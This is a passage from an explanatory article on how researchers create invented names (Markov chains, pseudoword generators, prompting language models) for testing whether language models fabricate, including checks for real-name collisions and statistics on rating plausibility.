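$$T(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{count}(a \to b)}{\sum_x \text{count}(a \to x)}$$

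where the sum covers everything that follows $a$ in the real names.

Take four cities, Lima, Milan, Turin and Tunis, and let each letter depend only on the one before it. Ignoring capitals and treating the start and end of a name as if they were letters, the counts are:

| Current letter | What follows it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | T twice, L once, M once | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| T | U twice | 1 |
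| U | R once, N once | 1/2 each |
| R | I once | 1 |
| I | L, M, N and S once each | 1/4 each |
| L | I once, A once | 1/2 each |
| M | I once, A once | 1/2 each |
| A | N once, (end) once | 1/2 each |
| N | (end) twice, I once | 2/3, 1/3 |
| S | (end) once | 1 |

The probability of a whole name is the product of its steps. "Turima", which starts like Turin and ends like Lima, takes seven steps, including the one that ends it:

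$$P(\text{Turima}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{64}$$

The same table gives "Turis" a probability of 1/16, higher than the 1/24 for Turin. Turís is a real town near Valencia, but it was not among the four source names, so a program that only filters out its source names would still output it.

The four source names have a combined probability of about 7.6%, so more than nine draws in ten give something else. Many of these results are too short or too long to be useful. "Tun" comes up one time in six, and the chain can also produce "Limilimilan" because the letter I can lead to L or M and back again. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a free program that reduces this problem. Rickmsd explains in *namemaker* that the program draws two candidates by default and keeps the one closer to the average length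 of the source names.

### How many letters the chain should remember

If each letter instead depends on the previous two, the only choice after the first letter comes after "Tu", which can be followed by R or N. The chain can therefore produce only Lima, Milan, Turin and Tunis, each with a probability of 1/4. More source names would bring back some variety. With Rimini on the list, "im" can be followed by I as well as A, so "Limini" becomes possible.

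The samples that Rickmsd generated from American boys' names show the same change on a longer list:

| Letters remembered | Sample names |
|---|---|
| 1 | Caxt, Restthan, Chulks |
| 2 | Dwarc, Alannox, Lukaid |
| 3 | Dylark, Eugendry, Ronny |
| 4 | Dyland, Willip, Hendrick |

When the program bases each letter on only the one before it, some of the names are close to random strings. When it uses the previous four, many look like misspellings, and a model asked about "Dyland" may reasonably answer about somebody called Dylan. The program uses three by default, as a compromise between these faults. It can still produce ordinary names such as "Ronny", because it excludes real names only if they are on its source list.

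Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set the length to three for cities, drugs, diseases and dictionary words, and to two for countries. They don't explain why countries differ, but the likely reason is that there are only about 200 of them. A chain with a long memory built from a short list has few places to branch, so it mostly reproduces names on the list. New and colleagues recommend at least 100 source words for their generator. For words of three to five letters, they recommend using pairs of letters instead of triples, because triples give results too close to existing words.

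"Three" means different things in these two programs, however. In namemaker, three letters determine the fourth, while New and colleagues join triples that overlap by two letters, so two letters determine the third. A tester who copies the number from one program to the other will get noticeably stranger or more familiar names.

### Half the names already exist

Chance matches like Turís turn out to be common. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad checked their names in two stages and lost about half of the cities, countries and drugs:

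| Kind of name | Generated | Left after first check | Left after web search | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 | 44% |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 | 55% |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 | 49% |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 | 66% |
| Dictionary words | 4,000 | 3,305 | No search | 83% |

The researchers first searched for the place names in GeoNames, a geographical database, including its alternative spellings. This removed 190 of the 500 cities. They then searched Google for phrases like "city Staakess" and dropped a name if the search returned a city whose name differed by only one or two letters. They checked the dictionary words only against English word lists, which may be why so many survived.

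The first check on drugs is harder to defend. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the invented names through SciSpaCy, software that finds biomedical terms in text, rather than looking them up, and removed every name it labelled a chemical. Such software can label a word by its form even if the word wasn't in its training data, so this step probably removed some of the most convincing invented names. The researchers also kept real drugs only if the software labelled them chemicals. A model could therefore tell the real names from the invented ones partly by how chemical they look.

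Some of the surviving names are still close to real ones. "Staakess" shares its first six letters with Staaken, a district of Berlin. "Candigemia", one of the invented diseases, is one letter away from candidemia, a bloodstream infection caused by *Candida* yeasts. If a model described that infection, it would probably be treating the name as a typing error, and a tester who counted the reply as fabrication would be measuring how readily the model corrects spelling.

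Longer nonce words are safer because they are much less likely to already be a surname, a brand or a word in another language. Alternating 20 consonants with 5 vowels, starting with a consonant, gives 200,000 possible five-letter strings and 20 million seven-letter ones.

### Reusing the names

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, reused these sets of statements to study 12 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025. To measure how well a model's support for one claim holds up alongside other claims it does not reject, they joined pairs of statements in the form "Given x, P" and estimated from the model's internal activity whether it still supported P. The score for P is the share of pairings in which support stays above a threshold. The sets include statements on which a model should suspend judgement,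 such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

Dies and colleagues preferred invented names to obscure real places because nobody outside the companies can establish whether a real place appeared in a model's training data. They checked place names against GeoNames and web searches, drug and disease names against biomedical sources and similar searches, and the rest against several English word lists. They can't guarantee that every string is absent from the training data, since they can't inspect all of it. They present the statements as deliberately unfamiliar claims rather than as a test of what the training data lacked.

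That caution is sensible, as their sample name "Alumil" shows. It appears as a drug, but it is also the name of a Greek company that makes aluminium window and door systems. A search for a medicine called Alumil could easily miss the company. "What is Alumil?" would therefore have a correct answer, even though "What does the drug Alumil treat?" would not.

Dies and colleagues call the chains "bigram" models, meaning they are based on pairs of letters, but the original paper gives a length of two only for countries. Anyone making comparable names should use the original paper's settings.

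Newer models may have been trained on the published names, as with any fixed list, but generating replacements takes seconds. From a list of 277 figures in Greek mythology, namemaker can make about 3,800 different names before it runs out. The checks take longer, particularly the web searches.

### Generators made for reading experiments

Psychologists have more experience than AI researchers in making fake words that people can't reject at a glance. For a long time they changed a letter or two in a real word, turning "clean" into "cleam", for example. But readers often recognise the original, especially when the word is long. New and colleagues give the example of "addomen", which is obviously meant to be "abdomen".

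Keuleers and Brysbaert (2010) introduced Wuggy, a generator that starts from a real word but changes more of it. The program divides each syllable into its opening consonants, vowel and closing consonants, then replaces some of these segments with others that the language allows in the same position. "Berlin" has six segments, B-e-r and l-i-n, and replacing the B and the i could give "Gerlun". By default, Wuggy keeps two out of three segments and matches the length of the word. It also looks for segments that follow each other about as often as those in the original, and relaxes this requirement step by step if it finds no candidate.

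Matching is useful in a fabrication test because it pairs each invented name with a real one. A tester could ask about Berlin and Gerlun in the same words, and any difference between the replies would be hard to attribute to length or syllable structure. A less famous city would be a better match, since a model may answer questions about Berlin more readily than about any other place with a name of similar length.

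Like Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, New and colleagues use a Markov chain, but their program also tracks where in a word each string of letters occurs, which keeps typical endings at the end. The six-letter French pseudoword "tensus" consists of four overlapping triples: "ten" from the start of "tennis", "ens" from the second position in "pensée", "nsu" from the third in "consul", and "sus" from the end of "dessus". The user supplies the source list, so a list of towns produces words that look like town names.

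To compare the generators, New and colleagues mixed real French words with pseudowords and ran the list through an algorithm that predicts whether each string is a word by comparing it with the most similar strings earlier in the list. In a test with uninflected words, the algorithm could distinguish real words from Wuggy's pseudowords but not from UniPseudo's. The drawback of similarity to real words is that more pseudowords are only one letter away from one. Of 100 eight-letter pseudowords from each program, this was true of 32 of UniPseudo's and 6 of Wuggy's.

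UniPseudo's result may be better for a reading experiment. Near misses matter more in a fabrication test, because a model can treat an invented name as a typo and respond to the real name it resembles. A tester should remove close neighbours of real names, whichever program made them. A person also needs to read the list, since the sample English pseudoverbs from New and colleagues include the real word "yelped". They advise generating about 150 candidates to get 50 good ones.

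### What unfamiliar names can test

A well-made nonce word simplifies scoring because a model can infer little from it. The name *Penapis lusitanica* suggests a Portuguese bee, whereas "dostab", one of the invented dictionary words, gives no such clue. If a model defines "dostab", it has either invented the meaning or confused the word with another.

Testers can also use nonce words to measure how much a question's wording contributes to fabrication. "Staakess" alone could be a city, a surname or a skin cream. "The city of Staakess" presupposes that it is a city, and a model that then describes its cathedral has relied largely on that presupposition. A tester can put the same nonce word into questions about a city, a drug and a painter and compare the fabrication rates, which would be impossible with *Penapis lusitanica* because it already looks like a species name.

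Names from a Markov chain can still suggest a meaning, because the chain copies frequent letter patterns and frequent endings are often meaningful. "Norminsk" sounds Russian or Belarusian because of "-insk", and "candigemia" ends in "-emia", which indicates a condition of the blood. "Soldovadago", another name from the original study, contains all of "Moldova" except its first letter. To avoid such clues, a tester would have to check the names for known endings and long strings shared with real names, or shorten the chain's memory and accept odder names.

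The main weakness of nonce words is that they look odd. A name with no familiar part may be easy to recognise as unfamiliar, so a model could abstain on it yet still confidently describe an invention with a more realistic name. The way a model splits text into tokens may also provide a clue. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that Google's Gemma models have a single token for "Albania", while Llama 3 splits it into "Al", "ban" and "ia". A newly invented country name will almost always be split into several tokens, so for a model like Gemma, the number of tokens is some evidence that a name is invented.

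Their results suggest that models do register something of the kind. The researchers trained a classifier on the internal activity of 16 open models from 2024, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters each. For the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B, the classifier identified almost all of the statements about invented dictionary words. When the researchers asked the same model to judge the statements, it called about a third of them false. That answer is odd for the negative statements, which make up half of the set. Calling "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging" false implies that the two invented words mean the same thing.

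The classifier may succeed by detecting that the model has no information about a dostab, or only by detecting that "dostab" is an unusual string. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest trying real facts that emerged after a model's training ended. Obscure real names would also help separate the two explanations. If a model shows as much doubt about a real village with a strange name as about Staakess, it is probably reacting to the strangeness.

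Nonce words are least suitable for long names. The name of a conference or legal case needs some recognisable words to be believable, and a title made entirely of nonce words would look like a foreign language. For these, a tester can put one nonce word in a familiar pattern, as in "the Staakess Herald", or join a nonce stem to a real ending, as drug companies do. This makes the name easier to believe, but the familiar part gives the model clues about what the name refers to.

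## Asking a language model to invent the names

A language model can produce a well-formed name for a battle, a bookshop or a brand of headphones in one step. The tester doesn't need a list of real names to cut up or a rule for ordering the words, and the results are seldom as garbled as "Hama Battle of Fort". But models often propose names that already exist or repeat the same few names, and some models produce harder test names than others.

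### A thousand terms, a fifth of them in use

The request can be very simple. For *HypoTermQA*, an early test of this kind, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) asked a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the 20 most popular topics on the internet, then for 50 hypothetical terms on each topic, composed of common words. They searched Google for every term in quotation marks and discarded any that returned a result.

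Only 790 of the 1,000 terms remained after the search, so about a fifth of the "hypothetical" terms were phrases that somebody had already used. In the worst topic, only 24 of the 50 were left. Some of the rejected phrases may have been chance matches with no fixed meaning, but a tester who skipped the search could not have known which.

One of the invented terms is "turbo-jump dribble", which could pass for a basketball move. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel paired each invented term with similar real ones from Wikipedia to make the questions harder. For this term, matching by title produced "Jump, Jive an' Wail", a swing song, while matching by definition produced the alley-oop, a real basketball play. Mentioning the alley-oop in a question makes the turbo-jump dribble easier to believe.

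The pairing also makes the score harder to interpret, because a reply counted as valid only if the model handled both terms properly. GPT-3.5 gave valid replies to 5.72% of the questions with an invented term, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, also from 2023, to 5.64%. The other 94% or so includes replies that ignored the invented term or denied the real one, so it is not a fabrication rate.

### Three models in rotation

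Bang and colleagues, who shuffled the species names, used a more elaborate procedure for their second set of invented entities, GeneratedEntities, which covers businesses, events and products.

1. Choose a seed. For a business, this is one of 6 types, such as a restaurant or a bar, and one of 90 cities. For an event, it is one of 6 types, such as a natural disaster, and a country. For a product, it is one of 25 types, such as headphones, with no place.
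2. Ask two language models to brainstorm names for that seed.
3. Have a third model combine their suggestions. The three models, all from 2024, are GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Nemo.
4. Look up each name with Brave Search, a web search service, and discard any that turns up.
5. Continue until there are 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 products.

Bang and colleagues did this three times, producing 650 names each time and 1,950 in all. They grouped the countries into three bands by how often books mention them, so that famous places would not dominate. They report using 90 countries but also describe drawing 20 from each band, which would make 60. Even 60 countries and 6 types of event allow 360 combinations, so few of the 300 events need to share both a country and a type.

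Each request comes with a cover story. For a business, the tester pretends to be opening a café in the chosen city and asks for a creative name that does not already exist there, adding "I want it to sound familiar." For an event, the tester claims to be writing fiction about the country, and for a product, to be launching a brand. These stories give the model an innocent reason to invent something, but they probably also affect the names. Someone opening a café wants a name that stands out, whereas many real cafés are named after their street or owner. Asking for an entry in a business directory might produce duller names. Dull names are hard to doubt, as the "Public Affairs Act" showed, but more of them would already exist.

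The test question then includes the seed along with the name, as in "I'm looking for information on a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse." Storyhouse is also a theatre and library in Chester, England, so the question has to keep the type and place, as with the invented drug Alumil. A name like "JetPrintIMIO", a printer brand from the same set, is safer on its own. It looks like two suggestions run together.

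### Do models recognise their own inventions?

The rotation is there because, according to Bang and colleagues, models often recognise that the names they generated do not exist. If that is right, a test written by GPT-4o alone would favour GPT-4o.

A model may be more likely to abstain when asked about names it invented itself. The request tells it to avoid existing names, and whatever information it uses to avoid them could also help it recognize that the invented ones are unfamiliar. But a model also proposes the names that are most natural to it, and it may treat those as real more readily than other names. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel raised both possibilities for GPT-3.5 and did not determine which was correct.

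Bang and colleagues tested the idea by letting one model at a time generate all the names. Mistral Nemo had its lowest fabrication rate, 74.62%, on names it had written itself, which fits their account. But its rate on the final mixed set was only slightly higher, at 76.12%. With 650 names, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise.

By contrast, Llama 3.1 405B's names were harder than the other generators' names, both for GPT-4o (here the May 2024 version) and for Llama 3.1 405B itself. If Llama recognised its own inventions, they should have been easier for it.

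The HypoTermQA results look similar. When Llama 2 70B wrote 20 terms and 180 questions in place of GPT-3.5, both GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 models did better on these than on the ones GPT-3.5 wrote. Twenty terms is a small sample, but together the two experiments favour the explanation that some generators write harder names over the explanation that models recognise names they invented.

Either effect is a good reason to use several generators. A tester who used only Llama 3.1 405B would have reported higher fabrication rates for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o itself had not changed. To check the rotation, Bang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as a generator with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the ranking of Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet stayed the same. This is only mildly reassuring, because three models can be ranked in only six ways, and the ranking can stay the same even if every rate moves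 by ten points.

The rotation also spreads out any advantage a model has on names it invented itself, but doesn't remove it, since all three generators are among the 13 models tested. That advantage can't have mattered much to the overall ranking, because two of the generators, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Nemo, had the lowest and second-highest rates on these names.

### Prompts written for a different purpose

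Two other projects have published careful rules for inventing names, but both use the names to study reasoning. They give a model documents about real things and matching documents with invented names, then compare its performance on the two. If the model does worse with the invented names, it was relying partly on what it had learned in training.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) built two such collections from about 161,000 linked facts. Its main rule is that the new names must be consistent. A person must get a person's name and a city must get a city's name, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. A name derived from another name must change to match it. The University of Toronto must become the University of Metrovale, and a city named after an explorer must get the explorer's new surname.

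These names would work tolerably well in a fabrication test, because "Caleb" and "-vale" are familiar. But Gu and colleagues only need names that make the model's stored facts useless, and such names can still belong to real things. For instance, Central Library becomes Oakwood Public Library. Several American towns are called Oakwood, and if one of them has a library by that name, it would do no harm in a document that describes a different library. If the model were asked about the name without a document, though, a correct answer about the real library could be mistaken for fabrication.

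Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, went much further to avoid real names. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, write 15 alternatives for each name in 100 passages from Wikipedia. Their prompt rules out:

- ordinary first names, surnames and place names, such as "Lucien" or "Redwick"
- slight changes to real names, and real roots with a thin ending such as "-ian"
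- endings typical of English towns and surnames, such as "-ton", "-bridge" and "-ford", where the result looks like a real name
- stock words such as "Nova", "Prime" and "Sigma"

The names must be easy for an English speaker to pronounce and should "read like plausible names while still looking clearly invented". The model's output includes a country called Velanthor, a "Telvoran Conflict" and a politician named Tarvien Molquesp. The researchers then searched for the names on Wikipedia and the web, and people reviewed them.

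Names that look invented are fine for a reasoning test, because the model has the passage in front of it and only needs to work out how many years separate two events in Velanthor. A hard fabrication test needs believable names, since a model asked who Tarvien Molquesp was may abstain merely because the name sounds like it comes from a fantasy novel. The ban on "-ton" and "-bridge" removes the endings that make an invented English village name believable.

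Some of the prompt is still worth keeping. Tighidet and colleagues tell the model to match each country with the word for its people and to fit names to their context, so that a humanitarian charity does not get a military name and a court does not sound like a company. A tester could combine these rules with a request for ordinary name parts, which the prompt forbids, and use searches to confirm that the named thing does not exist. More candidates would turn out to be real, but the remaining names would be harder to dismiss at a glance.

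### The same few people

A model that is free to invent any name may still choose similar ones from one request to the next. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, measured this for fictional experts. They tested nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly in March 2026. One set of 30 prompts asked for a single expert, for example a "plausible name for a fictional researcher in oncology". Another 30 asked for a pair, and a third set, not given to GPT, asked for a trio. The sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, was 1.0, so the repetition did not come from a setting that forces the most likely answer.

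The most repetitive version in each family gave these results:

| Family | Favourite name | Single-expert replies with it | Usual partner | Pair replies with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 20 of 30 | Marcus Chen | 7 of 30 |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 28 of 30 | Lena Petrova | 11 of 30 |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 7 of 30 | None | – |

The prompts covered marine biology, ancient Rome, vaccines and many other subjects, so the field made little difference to the name. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen also appeared together more often than chance would predict. Across the nine Claude versions, they were paired in 26 of 270 pair replies, compared with about 13 expected from independent choices, given how often each name appeared.

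The loss of variety is easy to put into numbers. If name $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a model's choices, the effective number of names is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

which equals 10 for ten equally common names and approaches 1 as one name takes over. The top name alone sets a ceiling. With a share of 20 in 30, as for Elena Vasquez in Claude Sonnet 4, the effective number is at most 2.25, and with Aris Thorne's 28 in 30 it is at most 1.15. A tester who sent Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 such requests would have 300 items and, in effect, little more than one name.

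That is the worst case. Asking for a list of names, as Bang and colleagues did, forces some variety within each reply, and their seeds add more. But the same name can still come first in one list after another.

Newer Claude versions used the name Elena Vasquez less often. The count fell from 20 for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, to 2 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, though it rebounded to 9 for Opus 4.5 in between. Brzozowski and Chung think the company deliberately suppressed the name, but a change in the training data could also explain the decline. The decline does not establish that the names have become more varied, because Elena Vasquez had replaced an earlier favourite, Elena Rodriguez, and models released since these tests may well overuse other names.

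A name that models favour also stops being unused, because people publish web pages and books written with models, and the name appears in them. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a repository for research papers, that are listed as published in two journals that do not exist. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search was by journal and not by author. A Spanish-language website about volcanoes now describes a Dr Elena Vasquez who spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, a volcano in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

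Suppose a tester asks a newer model about "the volcanologist Elena Vasquez" and it mentions Nyiragongo. The expert does not exist, but the model may be repeating a page from its training data rather than making the detail up. Real people are also called Elena Vasquez, just as there are real Natalie Kennedys. A web search would catch both problems for a name this common, but the tester would then have to reject most of the names the model proposes and keep asking for more.

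### Professor Eleanor Vance

*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test*, the source of the Mercer-Higgins exception and the Copenhagen Accords, shows that problems can remain even after a check for whether an invented name exists. In this protocol, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, questions another model about a concept such as natural selection. On the fourth turn, GPT-5.1 introduces a fictional expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", and asks the other model to evaluate the expert's view.

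The prompt for this turn tells GPT-5.1 to make up an expert and twice gives "Professor Eleanor Vance" as the example. Models tend to copy examples, so the name may well have appeared more often than intended. It has the same initials as Elena Vasquez and Elara Voss, which may be a coincidence.

Rahul Baxi, who wrote the test, checked every invention by hand and on Google Scholar. The Scholar search would establish that no such professor publishes in Zurich, but it is less suited to finding that Eleanor Vance is the main character of Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*. A model that recognised the character would have a reason to doubt the professor even if it didn't know the biology literature.

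A larger problem, which Baxi's paper acknowledges, is that nobody measured how hard the inventions were to recognize as fake. Professor Vance, the 1887 Copenhagen Accords and "non-local temporal coupling" give a model very different grounds for doubt. A university has thousands of obscure professors, and a model can't be expected to recognize them all, but an international agreement from 1887 should have left more written records. If one model were asked about more professors and another about more treaties, their scores would differ for that reason alone.

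Such differences are likely because the prompt tells GPT-5.1 to build the question around an example that the tested model gave two turns earlier. Two models that illustrate natural selection with different animals therefore get different questions. The test had 360 of these exchanges, covering 9 models, 8 concepts and 5 amounts of background text. Averaging over that many removes some of the luck, but it would not remove a systematic tendency for certain answers to lead to easier traps.

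### Names that several models invent independently

All these methods ask a model to invent names, but models also do so when nobody wants them to, and programming provides many examples. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, and a model writing code sometimes names a package that does not exist.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected such names from five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In April 2026 he gave each of them about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, a total of 2,282 different names. All five models independently invented 104 of these names.

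The models produced these 104 names in answers meant to be useful, with no cover story to shape them. Five models from four companies produced the same string, which is strong evidence that a name comes naturally to language models in general.

The models agreed on only some of the names. Churilov measured the overlap between two models as the number of names both invented, divided by the number that either invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 names out of 1,005, or 0.342, while the average over all pairs was 0.219. He suggests that the models may agree because they all learned a package's informal name from tutorials and forum posts, or because they extend a real naming convention to a case where it does not apply.

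Both reasons make the names awkward as test items. An informal name for a real package refers to something, much as "the Met" does. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from the name of a real package, so a model that describes the real one may simply have corrected the spelling. Another 4 belong to a naming scheme that a real organisation owns, and the remaining 46 fall into neither group.

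Some of the "invented" names in the study's first versions were real. Churilov originally reported 127 shared names, then checked them again in November 2026 and found, among other errors, that 26 came from correct code. In Python, the name for installing a package can differ from the name for using it. For example, a programmer installs scikit-learn but writes "sklearn" in the program. A checker who looks for the name used in the program in the list of installable packages may wrongly conclude that it does not exist.

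Churilov's five models had already fabricated these names once, so testing the same models on them would give a high fabrication rate by construction. The names would be a fairer test of other models, and they are most useful as a deliberately hard group alongside names from another source. The approach should also work in other fields. A tester could ask several models for reading lists on obscure subjects, collect the books that do not exist, and keep the titles that more than one model invented.

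### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is not to test the models that generated the names. This costs no money, but a tester who wants to rank all the leading models has to generate the names with a weaker or older one. It also only partly solves the problem, because models from different companies share some tendencies, as the package names show.

To keep the model from repeating its favourite names, the tester can ask for twenty at a time, drop any surname that has already appeared, and change the country or profession between requests. The tester then has to discard more and more names, and each added detail gives the tested model something to infer from. A tester can also draw the surnames at random from a public list and have the model write only the rest, though this makes it more likely that a real person shares the name. Banning particular words, as Tighidet and colleagues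 do with "Nova" and "Prime", is easy, but the ban list goes out of date when the model's favourites change. A long enough list also pushes the model towards implausible names such as "Tarvien Molquesp".

Searching takes more work than it seems. If about a fifth of the candidates fail, as in HypoTermQA, a tester who needs 1,000 names has to generate about 1,270. Close variants need a search too, as "levamisole dermatitis" showed. Churilov's check of 2,464 package names took 14,821 requests, using two methods for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Package registries at least hold a definite list of what exists, whereas there is no such list for bookshops or professors.

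A search showing that a name is unused can also go out of date. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, or roughly 1%. Publication did not seem to speed this up, although the study could have detected only a large effect. An error of one percentage point would be serious if the fabrication rate were 2%, though small if it were 50%, so it is best to repeat the search immediately before each new test.

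Human readers can notice when an invented name belongs to the heroine of a novel or sounds like marketing, but using them takes a lot of time. Tighidet and colleagues estimate that annotating 100 passages took about 200 hours, although this included writing questions and replacement rules as well as checking names.

To measure how difficult each name is, the tester first tries it on a few models that will not be in the final comparison and records how many describe it as if it were real. The tester then gives each model in the comparison the same names in the same wording. The trial requires a second round of questions and scoring, and the difficulty ratings may become outdated, because a name that was hard for the trial models can be easy for their successors.

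## What makes an invented name plausible, and how plausibility is rated

A trial on other models can show that one invented name draws more fabrication than another, but not why. The obvious explanation is that one name is more plausible, but "plausible" covers several properties, and a name can have some without the others. Tighidet and colleagues relied on this when they asked for names that were plausible but still looked clearly invented.

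Psychologists also use the word "plausible" loosely. Günther and Marelli (2016), in *Understanding Karma Police*, studied why "school bus" sounds sensible and "saddle olive" does not. They note that researchers use "plausible", "acceptable" and "meaningful" almost interchangeably, and often define plausibility as whatever people's ratings measure. Günther and Marelli treat all these words as labels for one quantity, which is reasonable for pairs of common English nouns. For invented names, though, at least five properties can vary separately.

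### Five properties

| Name | What it is meant to be | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entermolecule | A medical word | Familiar parts | Well-formed spelling |
| Amber Field | A bacterium | Well-formed spelling | Fit to the category |
| Vibrator third palatalization | A scientific term | Familiar parts | Coherent meaning |
| Purple vegetable | A term | Coherent meaning | Specificity |
| Dostab | An English word | Well-formed spelling | Familiar parts |

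Well-formed spelling follows the letter patterns of a language or field. "Entermolecule" is easy to read, but a doctor would expect an "o" after "enter". Longer names also need a plausible word order, which "Hama Battle of Fort" lacks.

A name can be spelled plausibly and still not fit its category. Jung and Gonen's program made "affirmoxy" out of legal vocabulary, and nothing is wrong with the spelling, but it looks more like a brand of antibiotic than a point of law. "Clutterine", from their medical vocabulary, is harder to judge because the ending "-ine" suits a drug but "clutter" suggests untidiness.

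Günther and Marelli studied coherent meaning, using existing ratings of how much sense 2,160 noun pairs made as single concepts, on a scale from 0 to 4. Half of the pairs occur in a large collection of online discussions, and the other half are the same pairs reversed, such as "pants bike" for "bike pants". Pairs scored higher when the whole could pass as a kind of the second noun, and when the first noun added something clear but not redundant. Familiarity with a pair raised its score mostly when the relation between the nouns was unclear.

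A tester can therefore make a new compound plausible by making its meaning obvious, but a model can then make sensible guesses about it, as with the paper titles Li and Shi invented.

Specificity doesn't depend on coherence. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis", another of Jung and Gonen's terms, seems to name one particular disorder, although "urodynamic" concerns the flow of urine and the carotid arteries are in the neck. "Purple vegetable" is coherent but names nothing in particular.

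The easiest property to count is whether a name's parts are familiar. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of repetitive names in stories by language models, looked up characters' first names in official registers. Giving the models a list of banned names reduced the share of registered names in German stories from 42.7% to 8.7%, because the models coined new ones. The German register covered only babies born in Berlin in 2023, so it may lack names common in their grandparents' generation. The study also distinguishes between whether a name is attested and whether it is appropriate. Kyle, for example, is a real first name but would not suit a Byzantine emperor. The study leaves judgments of appropriateness to human readers.

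### Two raters and 22 real names

Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate names from their benchmark for plausibility and specificity, each on a five-point scale. Plausibility meant looking realistic and well formed, so the plausibility scale combines several of the five properties. The sample had 50 terms and 60 entities, with only 10 real terms and 12 real entities for comparison. These real names came from the rarest tenth of each category.

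| Names | Property | Mean, invented | Mean, rare real | Real minus invented | p-value | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | −0.39 | 0.1275 | 0.0560 |
| Terms | Specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.19 | 0.7719 | 0.3968 |
| Entities | Plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.58 | 0.0799 | 0.3193 |
| Entities | Specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.98 | 0.0200 | 0.5520 |

The invented terms scored higher for plausibility than the real ones, perhaps because rare medical and scientific terms can look very odd to an outsider. A tester should therefore aim for invented names that score about the same as real names of the same kind, rather than a perfect 5.

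The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Jung and Gonen used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the names by rating and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Only the gap in the specificity of entities had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. This gap is probably real, since it is also the largest and raters agreed most about specificity, but a standard correction for four comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0125.

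Jung and Gonen describe invented and real entities as comparably plausible because they found no significant difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a guide to showing that a difference is negligible, identifies this as a common misreading. A non-significant result is an absence of evidence for a difference, which is much weaker than evidence that there is no difference.

A rough calculation shows how much room is left. Jung and Gonen give no standard deviations, so suppose that the ratings of different names have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the 12 real entities came on top of the 60 invented ones. The standard error of the difference between the group means is then

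$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{12}} \approx 0.32$$

The 95% confidence interval for the gap in plausibility runs from about −0.04 to 1.20 points, so the ratings are compatible with no difference or with real entities being over a point more plausible. A study of this size would detect a true gap of half a point only about one time in three.

Rating more invented names would hardly help. Even with a million of them, the standard error would be 0.29, because there are only 12 real names. Rating 60 real names instead would lower it to 0.18.

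To claim that two sets of names are equally plausible, a tester needs a different test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to set the smallest difference that would matter, such as half a point, and then use two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. On the assumptions above, about 70 invented and 70 real names would give an 80% chance of passing if the two sets were truly equal. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, also covers Bayes factors, which compare how well "no difference" and "some difference" predict the data.

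### What a kappa of 0.056 means

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of names that both raters scored the same, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater's scores had been assigned to names at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the plausibility of terms, the two raters had a kappa of 0.056, barely better than chance.

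The raters may still have agreed often. If each rater gave a 4 to 80% of the terms and a 5 to the rest, they would agree by chance on 68% of terms ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), and a kappa of 0.056 would mean they actually agreed on about 70%. If they had instead spread their scores evenly over all five points, the same kappa would mean they agreed on about 24%.

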